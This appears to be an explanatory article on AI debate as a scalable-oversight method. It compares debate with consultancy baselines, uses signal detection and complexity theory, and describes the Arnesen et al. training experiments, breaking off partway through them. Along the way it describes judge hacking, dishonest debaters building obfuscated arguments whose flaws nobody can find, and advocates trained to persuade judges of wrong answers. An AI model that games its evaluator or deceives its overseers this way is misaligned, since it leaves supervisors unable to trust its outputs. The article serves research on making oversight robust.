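# Does AI debate help judges through two-sidedness or through direct rebuttal?

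## Debate, consultancy and two explanations of the gap between them

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less or reasons less well than they do decides which answer is right. The judge can be a person or a smaller AI model. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls it one of the primary approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of training AI systems well when supervisors cannot check the systems' work unaided.

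The problem arises because someone or something has to decide which outputs training rewards. A program can do this for numerical answers, formal proofs and much computer code, but not for other work. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives summaries of long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values as examples. For these tasks, developers rely on ratings from people (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or from another AI model (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF). The rater may well be less capable than the model it rates, because a company has only its staff and earlier models to rate a new model, which may soon surpass both. If the rater makes systematic mistakes, training rewards the model for exploiting them. Winning a judge's approval this way, instead of by being right, is called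 judge hacking.

The amount of AI output adds to the difficulty. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, and it withdrew three of them for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

Experimenters need a baseline without an opponent to find out whether an opponent helps the judge. The usual one is consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). A single expert, the consultant, argues for one of two answers, and then the judge chooses between them. The experimenters assign the consultant's answer at random, so it is wrong half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, where a single system also seeks the approval of a rater who may be unable to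 tell true output from output that only sounds true.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that judge accuracy (the share of questions the judge gets right) was higher in debate than in assigned consultancy on all the tasks they tried. The cause of this gap is less clear.

### One question in both protocols

Many of the experiments use a hidden-passage task, in which the advocates can read a text and the judge learns about it only from what they write and quote. The texts are often science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, so general knowledge is little help to the judge. Software marks every quotation that matches the story word for word. Advocates can therefore quote selectively but cannot pass off an invented line as genuine.

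*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) includes a debate about a character called Teena. The question is who she is and what role she plays in the first two chapters. In both answers, she is the friend and neighbour of a character named Eddie and goes on a hike with him. In answer A, the correct one, they go prospecting, find no radioactivity and have lunch. In answer B, Eddie teaches her all about isotopes on the hike.

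Debater A opens with quotations about the search and the sandwiches. Debater B opens with a long, genuine quotation in which Eddie explains how scientists make elements radioactive inside an atomic pile. Neither has seen the other's opening speech. In the second round, A replies that this explanation comes from a conversation at dinner, well after the hike, and quotes Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. B, still answering A's opening, maintains that the hike is also an educational journey and quotes more of Eddie's physics. In the third round, A presses the point about the timeline, and B objects that A's focus on timing overlooks how Teena keeps learning throughout the story. The human judge concludes that the isotope talk seems to have happened at dinner and puts 85% on A.

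Consultancy removes one of the debaters. Khan and colleagues note that a lone consultant could easily find convincing quotations for either answer. If the experimenters assign answer B, the consultant quotes the passage about the atomic pile, and the software confirms the quotation. The judge could ask when the conversation took place, but would first have to suspect that the timing matters, and the consultant has no reason to mention the dinner.

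A real consultancy from the same study went much the same way. The question was why no one in a town knew who Haron Gorka was. He was an interstellar visitor, but the consultant had to argue that he was using a fake name. When the judge asked whether he might be a visitor from space, the consultant cited more townspeople who had never heard of him and left out a line about centuries spent visiting every habitable star system.

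### Two-sidedness and direct rebuttal

The Teena debate has both features that could explain why debate does better than consultancy. One is two-sidedness, meaning that the judge has the case for each answer, whether or not the advocates respond to each other. A judge who read only the two opening speeches could notice that A's quotations place the search and the lunch on the hike, while B's quotation doesn't show where Eddie was when he gave his explanation.

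The other explanation is direct rebuttal, where a debater sees what the other side said and then writes a speech answering it, as A does in the remark about the dinner. On this explanation, the judge gains because each debater exposes errors that the judge would have missed. This was the original hope for debate. On that view, debate favours honesty as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie.

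The two explanations predict different results when two advocates argue opposite sides without seeing each other's speeches. If debate helps mainly by presenting both sides, judges should do about as well as they do when the advocates can reply. If it helps mainly through rebuttal, much of its advantage over consultancy should disappear. Both could contribute, and how much each contributes could vary with the task and the advocates' skill.

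The line between them is a little blurred in practice, because advocates usually know the opposing answer from the start. For instance, the instructions that Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave their consultants contain both answers. An advocate for answer A could have opened with the dinner scene, guessing what the other side would have to quote. That would be an argument against answer B but not a direct rebuttal, because the other side had not spoken yet. An experiment that removes the replies leaves this kind of anticipation in place.

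### What changes between a consultancy and a debate

Comparing debate with assigned consultancy is not enough to show which explanation is correct, because the two formats differ in at least five ways. In debate, the judge also gets a case for the second answer. The judge sees both cases in one context and can weigh them against each other. The debaters can reply to each other. The judge may see a different amount of evidence. And if researchers trained the advocates to win, only the debaters had an opponent during training.

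Experimenters try to equalize the amount of evidence in debate and consultancy by letting the consultant write more. Michael and colleagues allowed each debater 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 of quotation, and doubled both limits for consultants. Khan and colleagues capped debaters at 150 words a speech and consultants at 300, so that either transcript could run to 900 words over three rounds. The evidence can still differ, because a consultant can use the extra words to repeat a quotation and selects everything to support one answer. Michael and colleagues also let judges decide when to stop, so the number of rounds could differ between protocols.

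An opponent also matters during training. A consultant in training can pick up any habit that sways the judge, such as making confident claims without evidence, because no opponent is there to expose it. A debater with the same habit may lose to one with better quotations. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, propose this as one source of debate's advantage. Training against an opponent would affect the opening speeches too, so it could help a judge who never read a reply.

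The studies also differ in smaller ways. Kenton and colleagues (2024) let the judge question the consultant but not the debaters. Arnesen and colleagues did not let the judge ask questions at all.

### Comparisons that take the differences apart

Arnesen and colleagues used three forms of consultancy to separate some of these factors. In single consultancy, the ordinary kind, one consultant argues for one assigned answer. Ensembled consultancy runs two single consultancies on the same question, one for each answer, and averages the judge's verdicts; the judge never sees both cases together. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches in one context, but neither consultant sees the other's.

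Suppose a credulous judge gives the correct answer a probability of 85% after hearing the case for it, and gives the wrong answer 70% after hearing the case for that answer. In single consultancy, this judge is right in one session and wrong in the other, which is no better than chance. The ensembled version averages the correct answer's probabilities from the two sessions, 85% and 30%, to get 57.5%, so the correct answer wins. Averaging cancels out the judge's general readiness to believe consultants and leaves the difference in strength between the two cases.

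The timing of turns in a debate determines who can answer whom. With simultaneous turns, neither debater sees the other's speech from the same round, so a one-round debate contains no direct rebuttal. With sequential turns, the second speaker can answer the first in the same round. Michael and colleagues had debaters write their opening statements simultaneously and take turns after that.

Other experiments start from an answer produced by an AI. In a proposer-critic debate, one system, the proposer, offers a solution and another, the critic, assesses or attacks it. The critic begins with a critique, which the proposer may then get to answer in a rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained models in this format both with and without the rebuttal.

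A critique introduces a second side and a direct reply in the same speech, so if a judge does better with a critic than with a lone proposer, either could be the reason. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic can agree or disagree with the proposer. This allows a third explanation, because the judge learns whether a second capable model agrees with the proposer and could benefit from that verdict even without following the argument.

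| Comparison | What it isolates | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Debate against single consultancy | Nothing on its own | All five differences at once |
| Ensembled against single consultancy | The case for the second answer | The judge reads more text and gives two verdicts |
| Double against ensembled consultancy | Reading the cases side by side | One verdict replaces an average of two |
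| Debate against double consultancy | Replies to the opponent | Training, unless the advocates in both had the same |
| Several simultaneous rounds against one | Replies to the opponent | More text and more chances to quote |
| Sequential against simultaneous turns | A reply within the same round | The second speaker gets the last word |
| Proposer with critic against proposer alone | A second side and a direct reply together | The critic's own verdict, if it may agree |
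| Critique with rebuttal against critique alone | The proposer's answer to the critique | More text, and the proposer speaks last |

The comparison of debate with double consultancy comes closest to answering the question. However, Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters against opponents but trained their consultants only for single consultancy, then evaluated those same consultants in the ensembled and double forms. Any difference between debate and double consultancy could therefore come from the debaters' replies to each other or from the training.

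### The coin flip as a weak baseline

Assigned consultancy has another weakness as a baseline that has little to do with the lack of an opponent. When an AI chooses which answer to defend, its choice gives the judge information. Random assignment removes that information, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50% however much the consultant knows. Kenton and colleagues (2024) concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason.

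In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) developed the objection and proposed an alternative. In assigned consultancy, the expert justifies a randomly chosen side and is rewarded in training with the probability the judge gives to that side. In open consultancy, the expert picks the side. Training is otherwise the same, and after training the expert's pick serves as the final answer.

Roger argues that if an untrusted AI expert chooses which answer to defend, training it to be convincing will push it towards the truth, even if it is deceptive, provided the truth is easier to argue for. With the credulous judge from the earlier example, the expert scores 85% when it argues for the correct answer and 70% when it argues for the wrong one, so it learns to pick the correct answer. The same judge did no better than chance when consultants were assigned their answers.

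Roger also thinks that open consultancy can sometimes beat debate. In one toy model in the post, the correct case is slightly more convincing on average, but each judgement is very noisy. A debate judge picks whichever case seems more convincing, and so is right only slightly more than half the time. The expert in open consultancy cannot predict the noise, so its best policy is always to argue for the side that is more convincing on average, which is the correct one.

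Akbir Khan, the first author of the study with the Teena debate, disputed this in a comment on the post. Khan argued that the truth is not guaranteed to be more convincing when the judge hears only one side. A judge might accept a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational, or one that it is irrational, after hearing only that argument. In a debate, Khan wrote, "it's the comparative analysis doing the work". If the false case is more convincing, a deceptive expert in open consultancy can choose it every time, while random assignment still makes the expert argue for the truth in half the sessions. The toy model avoids this concern by assuming that presenting two justifications together does not change how convincing either is. Roger granted that interactions between arguments often matter, and said that when they start to matter, and for which tasks, is an empirical question.

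A researcher involved in the original experiments explained in another comment on Roger's post that the coin flip was meant to make the accuracies comparable, and that no one intended assigned consultancy as a way of getting answers in practice. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it, without supervising anything. Comparing that score with the accuracy of a debate that starts from even odds would reveal little. On this view, open consultancy should be compared with a debate in which the AI also chooses the answer it defends.

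I find no fault with either position as far as it goes; they answer different questions.

Testing whether debate beats the best alternative use of an untrusted expert requires comparing it with open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Assigned consultancy, where the consultant is told which answer to defend, is enough for testing whether an opponent adds information when the judge starts from even odds.

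Experimenters have implemented open consultancy in different ways. Kenton and colleagues (2024) reused the assigned consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the model would have chosen. Elasky and colleagues had the proposer generate a solution and then argue for it, which removes what they call "forced false advocacy" from the baseline. Roger's argument requires a consultant trained to be convincing, but neither study trained its consultant this way.

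The objection mostly doesn't apply to ensembled and double consultancy. They also assign answers to consultants, but the judge hears a consultant for each answer on every question, so neither case goes unheard because of a coin flip.

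## Theory: what two separate statements can do and what replies add

In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Zachary Kenton, who co-led the 2024 experiments at Google DeepMind, says debate should beat its baselines because a judge who hears from both sides should be better informed. This reasoning applies equally to two advocates who never read each other's speeches. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on unreliable evidence, gives a rough estimate of how much a judge could gain from two such advocates.

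### Two noisy impressions instead of one

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the theory with the example of a person who hears possible footsteps on a foggy night and has to decide whether anyone is coming. The theory assumes that all the evidence combines into a single number. This number tends to be higher when someone is there, but it varies between occasions, so a high number doesn't prove that someone is there.

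A judge in single consultancy is in a similar position. Suppose each case gives the judge an impression of its strength. Impressions of correct cases follow a bell curve, and impressions of wrong cases follow another with a lower average. The distance between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), is called d′ ("d prime"). A judge with a d′ of zero cannot tell correct cases from wrong ones.

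After hearing one case, the judge does best to accept it if the impression is above the midpoint between the two averages, and to pick the other answer if the impression is below. The judge errs when noise pushes an impression across the midpoint, which is d′/2 from either average. The judge is therefore right with probability Φ(d′/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

After hearing a case for each answer, the judge can pick the answer with the stronger case. The averages are still d′ apart, but the decision now depends on the difference between two noisy impressions. If their noise is independent, the difference has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single impression, and the judge is right with probability Φ(d′/√2). Since √2 is less than 2, this is higher than Φ(d′/2) whenever d′ is positive.

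A judge who is right 68% of the time after reading one case has a d′ of about 0.94, which is twice 0.47, the point below which about 68% of a standard bell curve lies. Dividing 0.94 by 1.41 gives about 0.66, and about 75% of the curve lies below that point. A second case would therefore raise the judge's accuracy from 68% to about 75%, even if its author never saw the first. Experimenters have measured accuracies close to both figures.

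This calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that correct and wrong cases leave equally noisy impressions, that the noise is independent, and that the judge has no bias. Landy warns that people comparing two stimuli often violate such assumptions, for instance by favouring one of the two positions.

Bias matters a lot here because judges of a lone consultant may be too ready to believe what they hear. If a judge accepts a share H of correct cases and a share F of wrong ones, accuracy on single cases is 0.5 + (H − F)/2, according to the University of Birmingham's *Signal Detection Theory*. A credulous judge who accepts 90% of correct cases and 54% of wrong ones is right 68% of the time, the same as the unbiased judge. But the credulous judge has a higher d′, about 1.18, and once comparing two cases cancelled out the credulity, accuracy would rise to about 80%.

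Correlated noise can move accuracy above or below 75%. A confusing question may make both cases look weak, and comparing them removes this shared effect, so accuracy rises above 75%. But both advocates may be arguing over the same ambiguous passage, so whatever makes one case look strong makes the other look weak. In the extreme, the judge learns nothing new from the second case and accuracy stays at 68%.

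Under the original assumptions, a second case never adds more than about eight percentage points. The gain is largest for a judge who is right about 80% of the time with one case and about 88% with two. A judge who starts at 55% reaches only 57%. If debate beats single consultancy by much more than eight points, something else must be contributing, such as the debaters' replies or a bias that the comparison removes.

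In this model, it makes no difference whether the judge reads the two cases together. The average in ensembled consultancy favours whichever case the judge rated higher, and a judge in double consultancy does the same, so the two should be equally accurate. If double consultancy does better, one case must be changing how the judge reads the other, perhaps by revealing that a quotation left something out.

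### Refuting a lie

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) hope that replies will help judges. They treat it as an empirical question whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in any particular setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, who advise a judge on where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. A judge who heard only these two proposals might well choose Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each reply could change the judge's mind, and Alice had no reason to bring up passports until Bob proposed Bali.

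The debate leaves out many other things relevant to the choice, such as Bali's beaches and Alaska's summer weather. Irving and colleagues describe the full case for an answer as a tree of arguments, objections and answers to those objections. A debate follows one path through this tree, with the debaters taking turns choosing the branch that most damages the other side. If both debaters are strong, the end of the path is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell which of two opening moves is better but can count the score after two strong players finish the game.

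The path is informative only if the debaters stick to it. If Alice had responded to the Bali proposal by switching to Hawaii, Bob should have won, because she would have conceded that Alaska was not the best answer.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment, with images of handwritten digits in place of arguments. The judge was a program that had to recognise a digit from a few pixels. It was right 88.9% of the time when two opposing agents took turns choosing six pixels, and 59.4% of the time when the six pixels were random. Each agent could respond to the other's choices, but the comparison with random pixels can't show whether responding mattered. Two agents that chose their pixels separately might also have done much better than random selection.

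### A calculation with 1,024 steps

The argument for replies is clearest in disputes about long calculations, for which Irving and colleagues describe a procedure based on repeated halving.

Suppose a calculation starts from a known number and applies a simple rule 1,024 times. The judge has time to apply the rule only once. Alice makes an error in step 700 and so announces the wrong final result. Bob disputes it.

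Alice first has to state the number after step 512. Bob accepts it, so the error must be in steps 513 to 1,024. Next, Alice states the number after step 768. Bob rejects it, which leaves steps 513 to 768. Alice's number after step 640 is right and the one after step 704 is wrong, so 64 steps remain after four halvings. Six more halvings leave only step 700. Alice and Bob now agree on the number before this step and disagree on the number after it. The judge applies the rule once and sees that Alice is wrong.

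Alice could lie about the intermediate numbers, but this would only move the error. As long as the debaters agree about the start of a range and disagree about its end, at least one step in between must be wrong. If Alice had been right from the beginning, Bob's objections would have led to a step that the judge finds correct.

Now suppose Alice and Bob each make one short statement without seeing the other's. Alice gives the wrong result, Bob gives the right one, and each shows the judge one step of the working. Alice shows a step that contains no error, so both steps check out. Bob cannot object to step 700, because Alice has not yet stated a number for it. The judge has heard both sides, but the judge's one check still gives no way to choose between the two results.

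The judge can't decide between the debaters because their statements are short. If both debaters wrote out all 1,024 numbers, the judge could look for the first line where the lists differ and check that step. The debaters wouldn't need to reply to each other, but the judge would have to do the searching.

One reply can instead show the judge where to look. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a debate in which Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob points to one that is wrong. If the calculation consists of 1,024 elementary logical operations, the judge needs to read only 13 bits. Ten bits give the location of the operation Bob picked, and the other three give its inputs and output.

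Debaters need repeated halving when a calculation is too long to write out. Each extra halving doubles the length of calculation they can handle, so 100 halvings are enough for about 10³⁰ steps, and the judge still checks only one step. The same problem can arise with AI reasoning because, according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a version of a computation that people can check may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short.

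Some of the benefit of narrowing a claim down does not require an opponent. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person who questions a single AI model and checks small pieces of its argument. For example, if a conference organiser wants to know whether a schedule contains conflicts, checking one randomly chosen requirement out of J will expose a bad schedule with probability at least 1/J. Zhang and colleagues also find conditions under which several small checks are reliable enough but one large check with the same total effort is not.

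Small checks work well if J is small or if the argument has many flaws. In a 1,024-step calculation with one error, a random check has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the error. In the halving procedure, the judge needs only one check, because Bob knows where the error is.

### What each format can decide in principle

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require, allows a more general comparison. Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and let the debaters have unlimited computing power. Each format then corresponds to the class of yes-or-no questions that the judge will answer correctly if the debaters play perfectly. Irving and colleagues list no class for two statements written without either debater seeing the other's,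 but complexity theorists call that class S₂P.

| What the judge receives | What makes the answer "yes" | Class |
|---|---|---|
| One statement | Some statement passes the judge's check | NP |
| Two statements, neither made with sight of the other | The "yes" side has a statement that wins whatever the "no" side states (if the answer is "no", the reverse holds) | S₂P |
| One statement and a reply | Some statement survives every possible reply | Σ₂P |
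| Many alternating statements | The "yes" side can win however the "no" side replies | PSPACE |

One statement can prove that a large sudoku puzzle has a solution by giving a filled-in grid, which the judge can check quickly, however long it took to find. But no single grid shows that a puzzle has no solution.

With two separate statements, the side that is right needs one statement that beats anything the other side might say. If the second speaker can reply, they only need to beat what the first speaker actually said. With many alternating statements, debate can settle far more problems, up to those in the complexity class PSPACE. These include perfect play in games of limited length, and simulations that run for an exponential number of steps with limited memory, which the debaters can settle by repeatedly halving the stretch they disagree about.

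Each class in the table contains the ones before it. Complexity theorists expect each to be strictly larger than the last, although nobody has proved this. If they are right, a second statement helps even without replies, one reply helps somewhat more, and a long exchange helps most. The judge need not read much of that exchange. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that whatever debate can decide, it can decide with a judge who reads only on the order of 20 bits of the transcript for an input of a million bits.

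Irving and colleagues present these results as analogies and don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. Experiments also differ from the theory because they usually have only a few rounds. As far as anyone knows, debate with a fixed number of rounds can't solve every problem in PSPACE.

### When the choice of reply is itself evidence

In the halving procedure, replies help because they expose a false statement. In *Debates and Decisions*, the economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) used a small model to show that replies can also help when nobody can lie.

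Glazer and Rubinstein model a debate in which two debaters try to persuade a listener who has to choose between two outcomes. Five equally important aspects of the matter each favour one outcome or the other, which gives 32 possible states, and the right outcome is the one that at least three aspects favour. Both debaters know which outcome each aspect favours, but the listener doesn't. A debater can reveal an aspect only if it favours that debater's side. There is time for two arguments in total, and the listener decides who has won by a rule fixed in advance. Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rules that lead to the fewest mistakes across the 32 states when the debaters play to win.

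If only one debater speaks and any two arguments are enough to win, the listener makes ten mistakes, one for each state in which exactly two aspects favour the speaker. Requiring the two arguments to come both from aspects 1, 2 and 3, or both from aspects 4 and 5, reduces the mistakes to four, the minimum with one speaker. A speaker with three favourable aspects always has two in one of these groups, so all four mistakes are in the speaker's favour.

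If the two debaters instead each make one argument at the same time, the best rule leads to five mistakes, because the outcome is effectively a coin toss in ten of the states and each counts as half a mistake. If the second debater hears the first argument before answering, the minimum is three mistakes.

If all 32 states are equally likely, the listener is right about 88% of the time with one speaker, 84% with two simultaneous speakers, who present both sides without replies, and 91% with a speaker and a reply. The total number of arguments is the same in all three formats, so more evidence cannot explain the differences.

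The reply helps because it reveals something about the arguments the second debater didn't make. Under the best sequential rule that Glazer and Rubinstein describe, the only winning answer to aspect 1 is aspect 2. Aspect 3 is worth just as much, but a debater who answers aspect 1 with aspect 3 loses. Choosing aspect 3 amounts to admitting that aspect 2 favours the other side, so the listener learns about aspect 2 even though neither debater mentioned it. If the debaters speak at the same time, neither is answering the other, so the listener cannot draw this conclusion.

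The strength of a counterargument therefore depends on what it answers. Under the same rule, aspects 1 and 3 each fail as an answer to the other. If each argument had a fixed weight, one of them should beat the other.

People seem to have similar intuitions. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students in Tel Aviv to imagine a debate about whether education was improving in the world's capitals. An opponent had cited a decline in Bangkok, and the students could answer with an improvement in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels. Half of them chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. Another 62 students were told that the opponent had cited Amsterdam instead, and 78% of them chose Brussels. Glazer and Rubinstein think these surveys support the intuition but that it needs more testing.

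It is less clear that a real judge would benefit, because the best rule is arbitrary and hard to state. A more natural rule, which requires the second debater to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city and any other city with one from outside the Far East, leads to seven mistakes. Letting only one debater speak and requiring two cities from the same group leads to four. So in this model, a reply helps a listener who follows exactly the best rule, but can lead to more mistakes otherwise.

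Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a format that leads to no mistakes. The first debater lists three aspects as favourable, without proving any of them, and the second debater wins by proving that one of the three is not. The first debater can list three truly favourable aspects exactly when a majority of the aspects are in their favour. The second debater has to speak after the first, because they need to know which aspects are on the list.

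### Flaws that nobody can find

The halving procedure assumes that Bob can tell which half contains the error. But Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that the honest debater could not find. They call this an obfuscated argument.

One of their examples concerns RSA-2048, an enormous number whose prime factors are extremely hard to find. An honest debater can use a standard test to show that the number is not prime, so it must have smaller prime factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but to say which, the honest debater would have to know where the factors are. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere,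 and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's proof.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would cause trouble, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on finding factors. They were more worried about the physics questions in their experiments. As far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments that looked just like honest ones for all these questions.

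Their recipe starts with the answer the debater has to defend. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues that this claim supports the answer. The debater repeats the process for each new claim. Eventually, the debater either is defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything. The debater doesn't need to know which assumptions are false, and the opponent may not know either.

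If the judge checks one step of an obfuscated argument, that step will almost always be correct, as every step of an honest argument is. The judge can tell the two arguments apart only by checking a large share of the steps, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

If Bob cannot find the error in the 1,024-step calculation, he has to guess in each of ten rounds which half of the remaining steps contains it. His chance of guessing right every time is 1 in 1,024, the same as the judge's chance of finding the error by checking one step at random. If he guesses wrong in any round, the judge ends up checking a correct step, and Alice wins.

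Obfuscation also undermines the complexity results. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, judges can trust only answers to questions in the class MA instead of PSPACE. MA, which is close to NP, covers questions that a judge can settle by reading one statement and checking it using random choices. A long exchange therefore loses most of its theoretical advantage if the debaters cannot find each other's errors.

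### Estimating where an error might be

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) responded by giving Bob an easier task. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true and does not have to say where the error is. Alice then picks a claim for which Bob's probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim until it reaches one a person can judge.

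Suppose Alice breaks a false claim into ten smaller ones, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. The payoff is proportional to Bob's error, so to gain much, Alice would have to pick the false claim, where Bob is off by 90 percentage points. She can only guess, and will probably pick a true claim, where he is off by just ten. Bob therefore wins when neither side can find the flaw, whereas Alice won in the original procedure.

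But Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by casting a little doubt on every part. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require Alice's argument to be stable. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ times ε, for some modest number ρ. The current version of their proof, from July 2026, corrects an error in their original definition of stability.

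The paper uses medical evidence as an example of a stable argument. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion follows the majority. A sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, and ρ is 4. If the conclusion instead requires all of q claims to be true, a single mistake would overturn it, and ρ is q. Many mathematical proofs may be like this. The protocol rejects a correct proof if Alice cannot find a stable way to present it.

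*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Its guarantee holds for each question, whereas the earlier one held only on average over many questions. Bob can object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses if the objection is correct. If Bob doesn't object, he picks one of the smaller claims at random, with odds calculated from the argument's structure. If Alice is wrong, each round leads to another false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ, so the chance of catching her after d rounds is at least 1/ρ^d.

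The guarantee differs greatly between the two kinds of argument. Suppose a claim rests on three levels of evidence, with each item depending on 99 more and two-thirds of the evidence in favour at every point. The bottom level has 970,299 items, but ρ is at most 4 at each level, so one debate catches a false claim at least 1 time in 64. In the 1,024-step calculation, both halves have to be right, so ρ is 2 at each of ten levels, and one debate is again guaranteed to catch a false claim only 1 time in 1,024. The same work proves that no other protocol can do substantially better on such problems if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

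In this protocol, Bob needs to understand how the argument fits together but need not know what is wrong with it. A computer program could play Bob's role. So for stable arguments, much of the benefit of replies comes from breaking the claim into parts and checking one of them, and less comes from an opponent's insight.

### What removing the replies should show

Comparing debate with double consultancy by equally capable advocates is an ablation experiment, which removes one component (here, the replies) to see how much it contributed.

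If the signal detection model is right, removing the replies should not make judges less accurate. This is most plausible for questions where each case depends on a few pieces of evidence that the judge can weigh without help, as in many short reading tasks. Judges should still be more accurate with two separate cases than with one, by up to about eight points for an unbiased judge and by more for a credulous one.

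If the refutation argument is right, judges should do worse without replies when the decisive objection depends on what the other side chose to say, as with the remark about the dinner in the Teena debate. The loss should be small when there is only one tempting case for the wrong answer, because an advocate can anticipate it, and larger when there are many.

When a chain of reasoning is long, replies may not help the judge for several rounds, until later ones settle the question. After three halvings of the 1,024-step calculation, 128 steps remain, and a judge who can check only one is hardly better off than at the start. An experiment with two or three rounds could therefore find no benefit even if ten rounds would have been decisive. If the whole solution fits on the page, the first reply should give nearly all the benefit, because the critic can point directly to the error.

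Glazer and Rubinstein's model suggests that a reply also helps when there is much more evidence than the debaters have time to present, but only if the judge draws the right conclusions from what the reply leaves out. A human or AI judge might not do this without special instructions.

The theories' predictions differ most for difficult mathematics and other arguments in which every step has to hold. The halving procedure implies that replies should matter most there, but if the debaters cannot find the flaws, replies should matter least there, and prover-estimator debate would not help much either. Experimenters could find out which applies by asking the debaters to locate the error in a wrong solution before the debate begins. Replies should raise the judge's accuracy on the questions where the debaters find the error and do little on the rest.

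## Experiments with two advocates who never see each other's arguments

Arnesen and colleagues introduced ensembled and double consultancy in 2024 to find out why debate does better than a lone consultant. Their judge was right 77% of the time in debate and 68% in single consultancy. In double consultancy, where the judge sees both cases but no replies, it was right 75% of the time. Double consultancy therefore achieved seven points of debate's nine-point gain without replies, and the other two points may not have come from replies either.

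### The questions, the advocates and the judge

The experiment used a hidden-passage task with questions from the harder part of QuALITY. One advocate defended the correct answer, and the other defended the wrong answer that QuALITY's annotators considered most tempting. Arnesen and colleagues tested their models on 433 questions after leaving out some that overlapped with the training material.

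The advocates were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, adapted to read a whole story. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo, a far more capable model from OpenAI. It reasoned better than the advocates, and its only disadvantage was that it could not read the story.

Both models are now old. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026, as the shutdown date for GPT-4 Turbo and for customers' fine-tuned (further trained) versions of GPT-4, so other researchers can't simply rerun the experiment with the original judge.

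Each debate had two turns, and the debaters wrote at the same time in each. Both wrote an opening speech, then read the other's opening and wrote a second speech. The judge read all four speeches, picked a winner and gave a confidence between 50% and 100%. A consultant also wrote two speeches, but saw only its own opening before writing the second.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4 Turbo gave overconfident probabilities as a judge and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time. This would have made single consultancy look worse than necessary. Arnesen et al. therefore fine-tuned the judge to imitate human judges' verdicts on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from earlier experiments by Michael et al. and Khan et al. In consultancy, they also instructed the judge to trust only verified quotations and to reject an answer if the consultant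 would have had stronger arguments for it had it been correct.

### Training the advocates to win

Arnesen and colleagues first trained the advocates to imitate about 2,500 speeches from the same earlier experiments, most by GPT-4 Turbo and some by people. They then used preference optimisation, which uses pairs of a model's outputs to make the model more likely to produce the better one in each pair.

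To create the pairs, they had one debater write two versions of its opening speech. The debate then continued separately from each version, and in each continuation the same debater wrote two versions of its second speech. This produced four complete debates and three pairs of speeches. Each speech's score was the judge's final confidence in that debater's answer, averaged over the debates that contained the speech. The score did not depend on which answer was correct, so a debater defending a wrong answer gained just as much from persuading the judge.

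Arnesen and colleagues trained on how much better one speech scored than another, whereas standard preference optimisation uses only which speech did better. If two speeches by a debater had scores C₁ and C₂, the training target for the probability that the first was better was σ(7(C₁ − C₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The target was about 80% for scores of 0.80 and 0.60, but about 53% for 0.62 and 0.60, so a near tie had little effect on the model.

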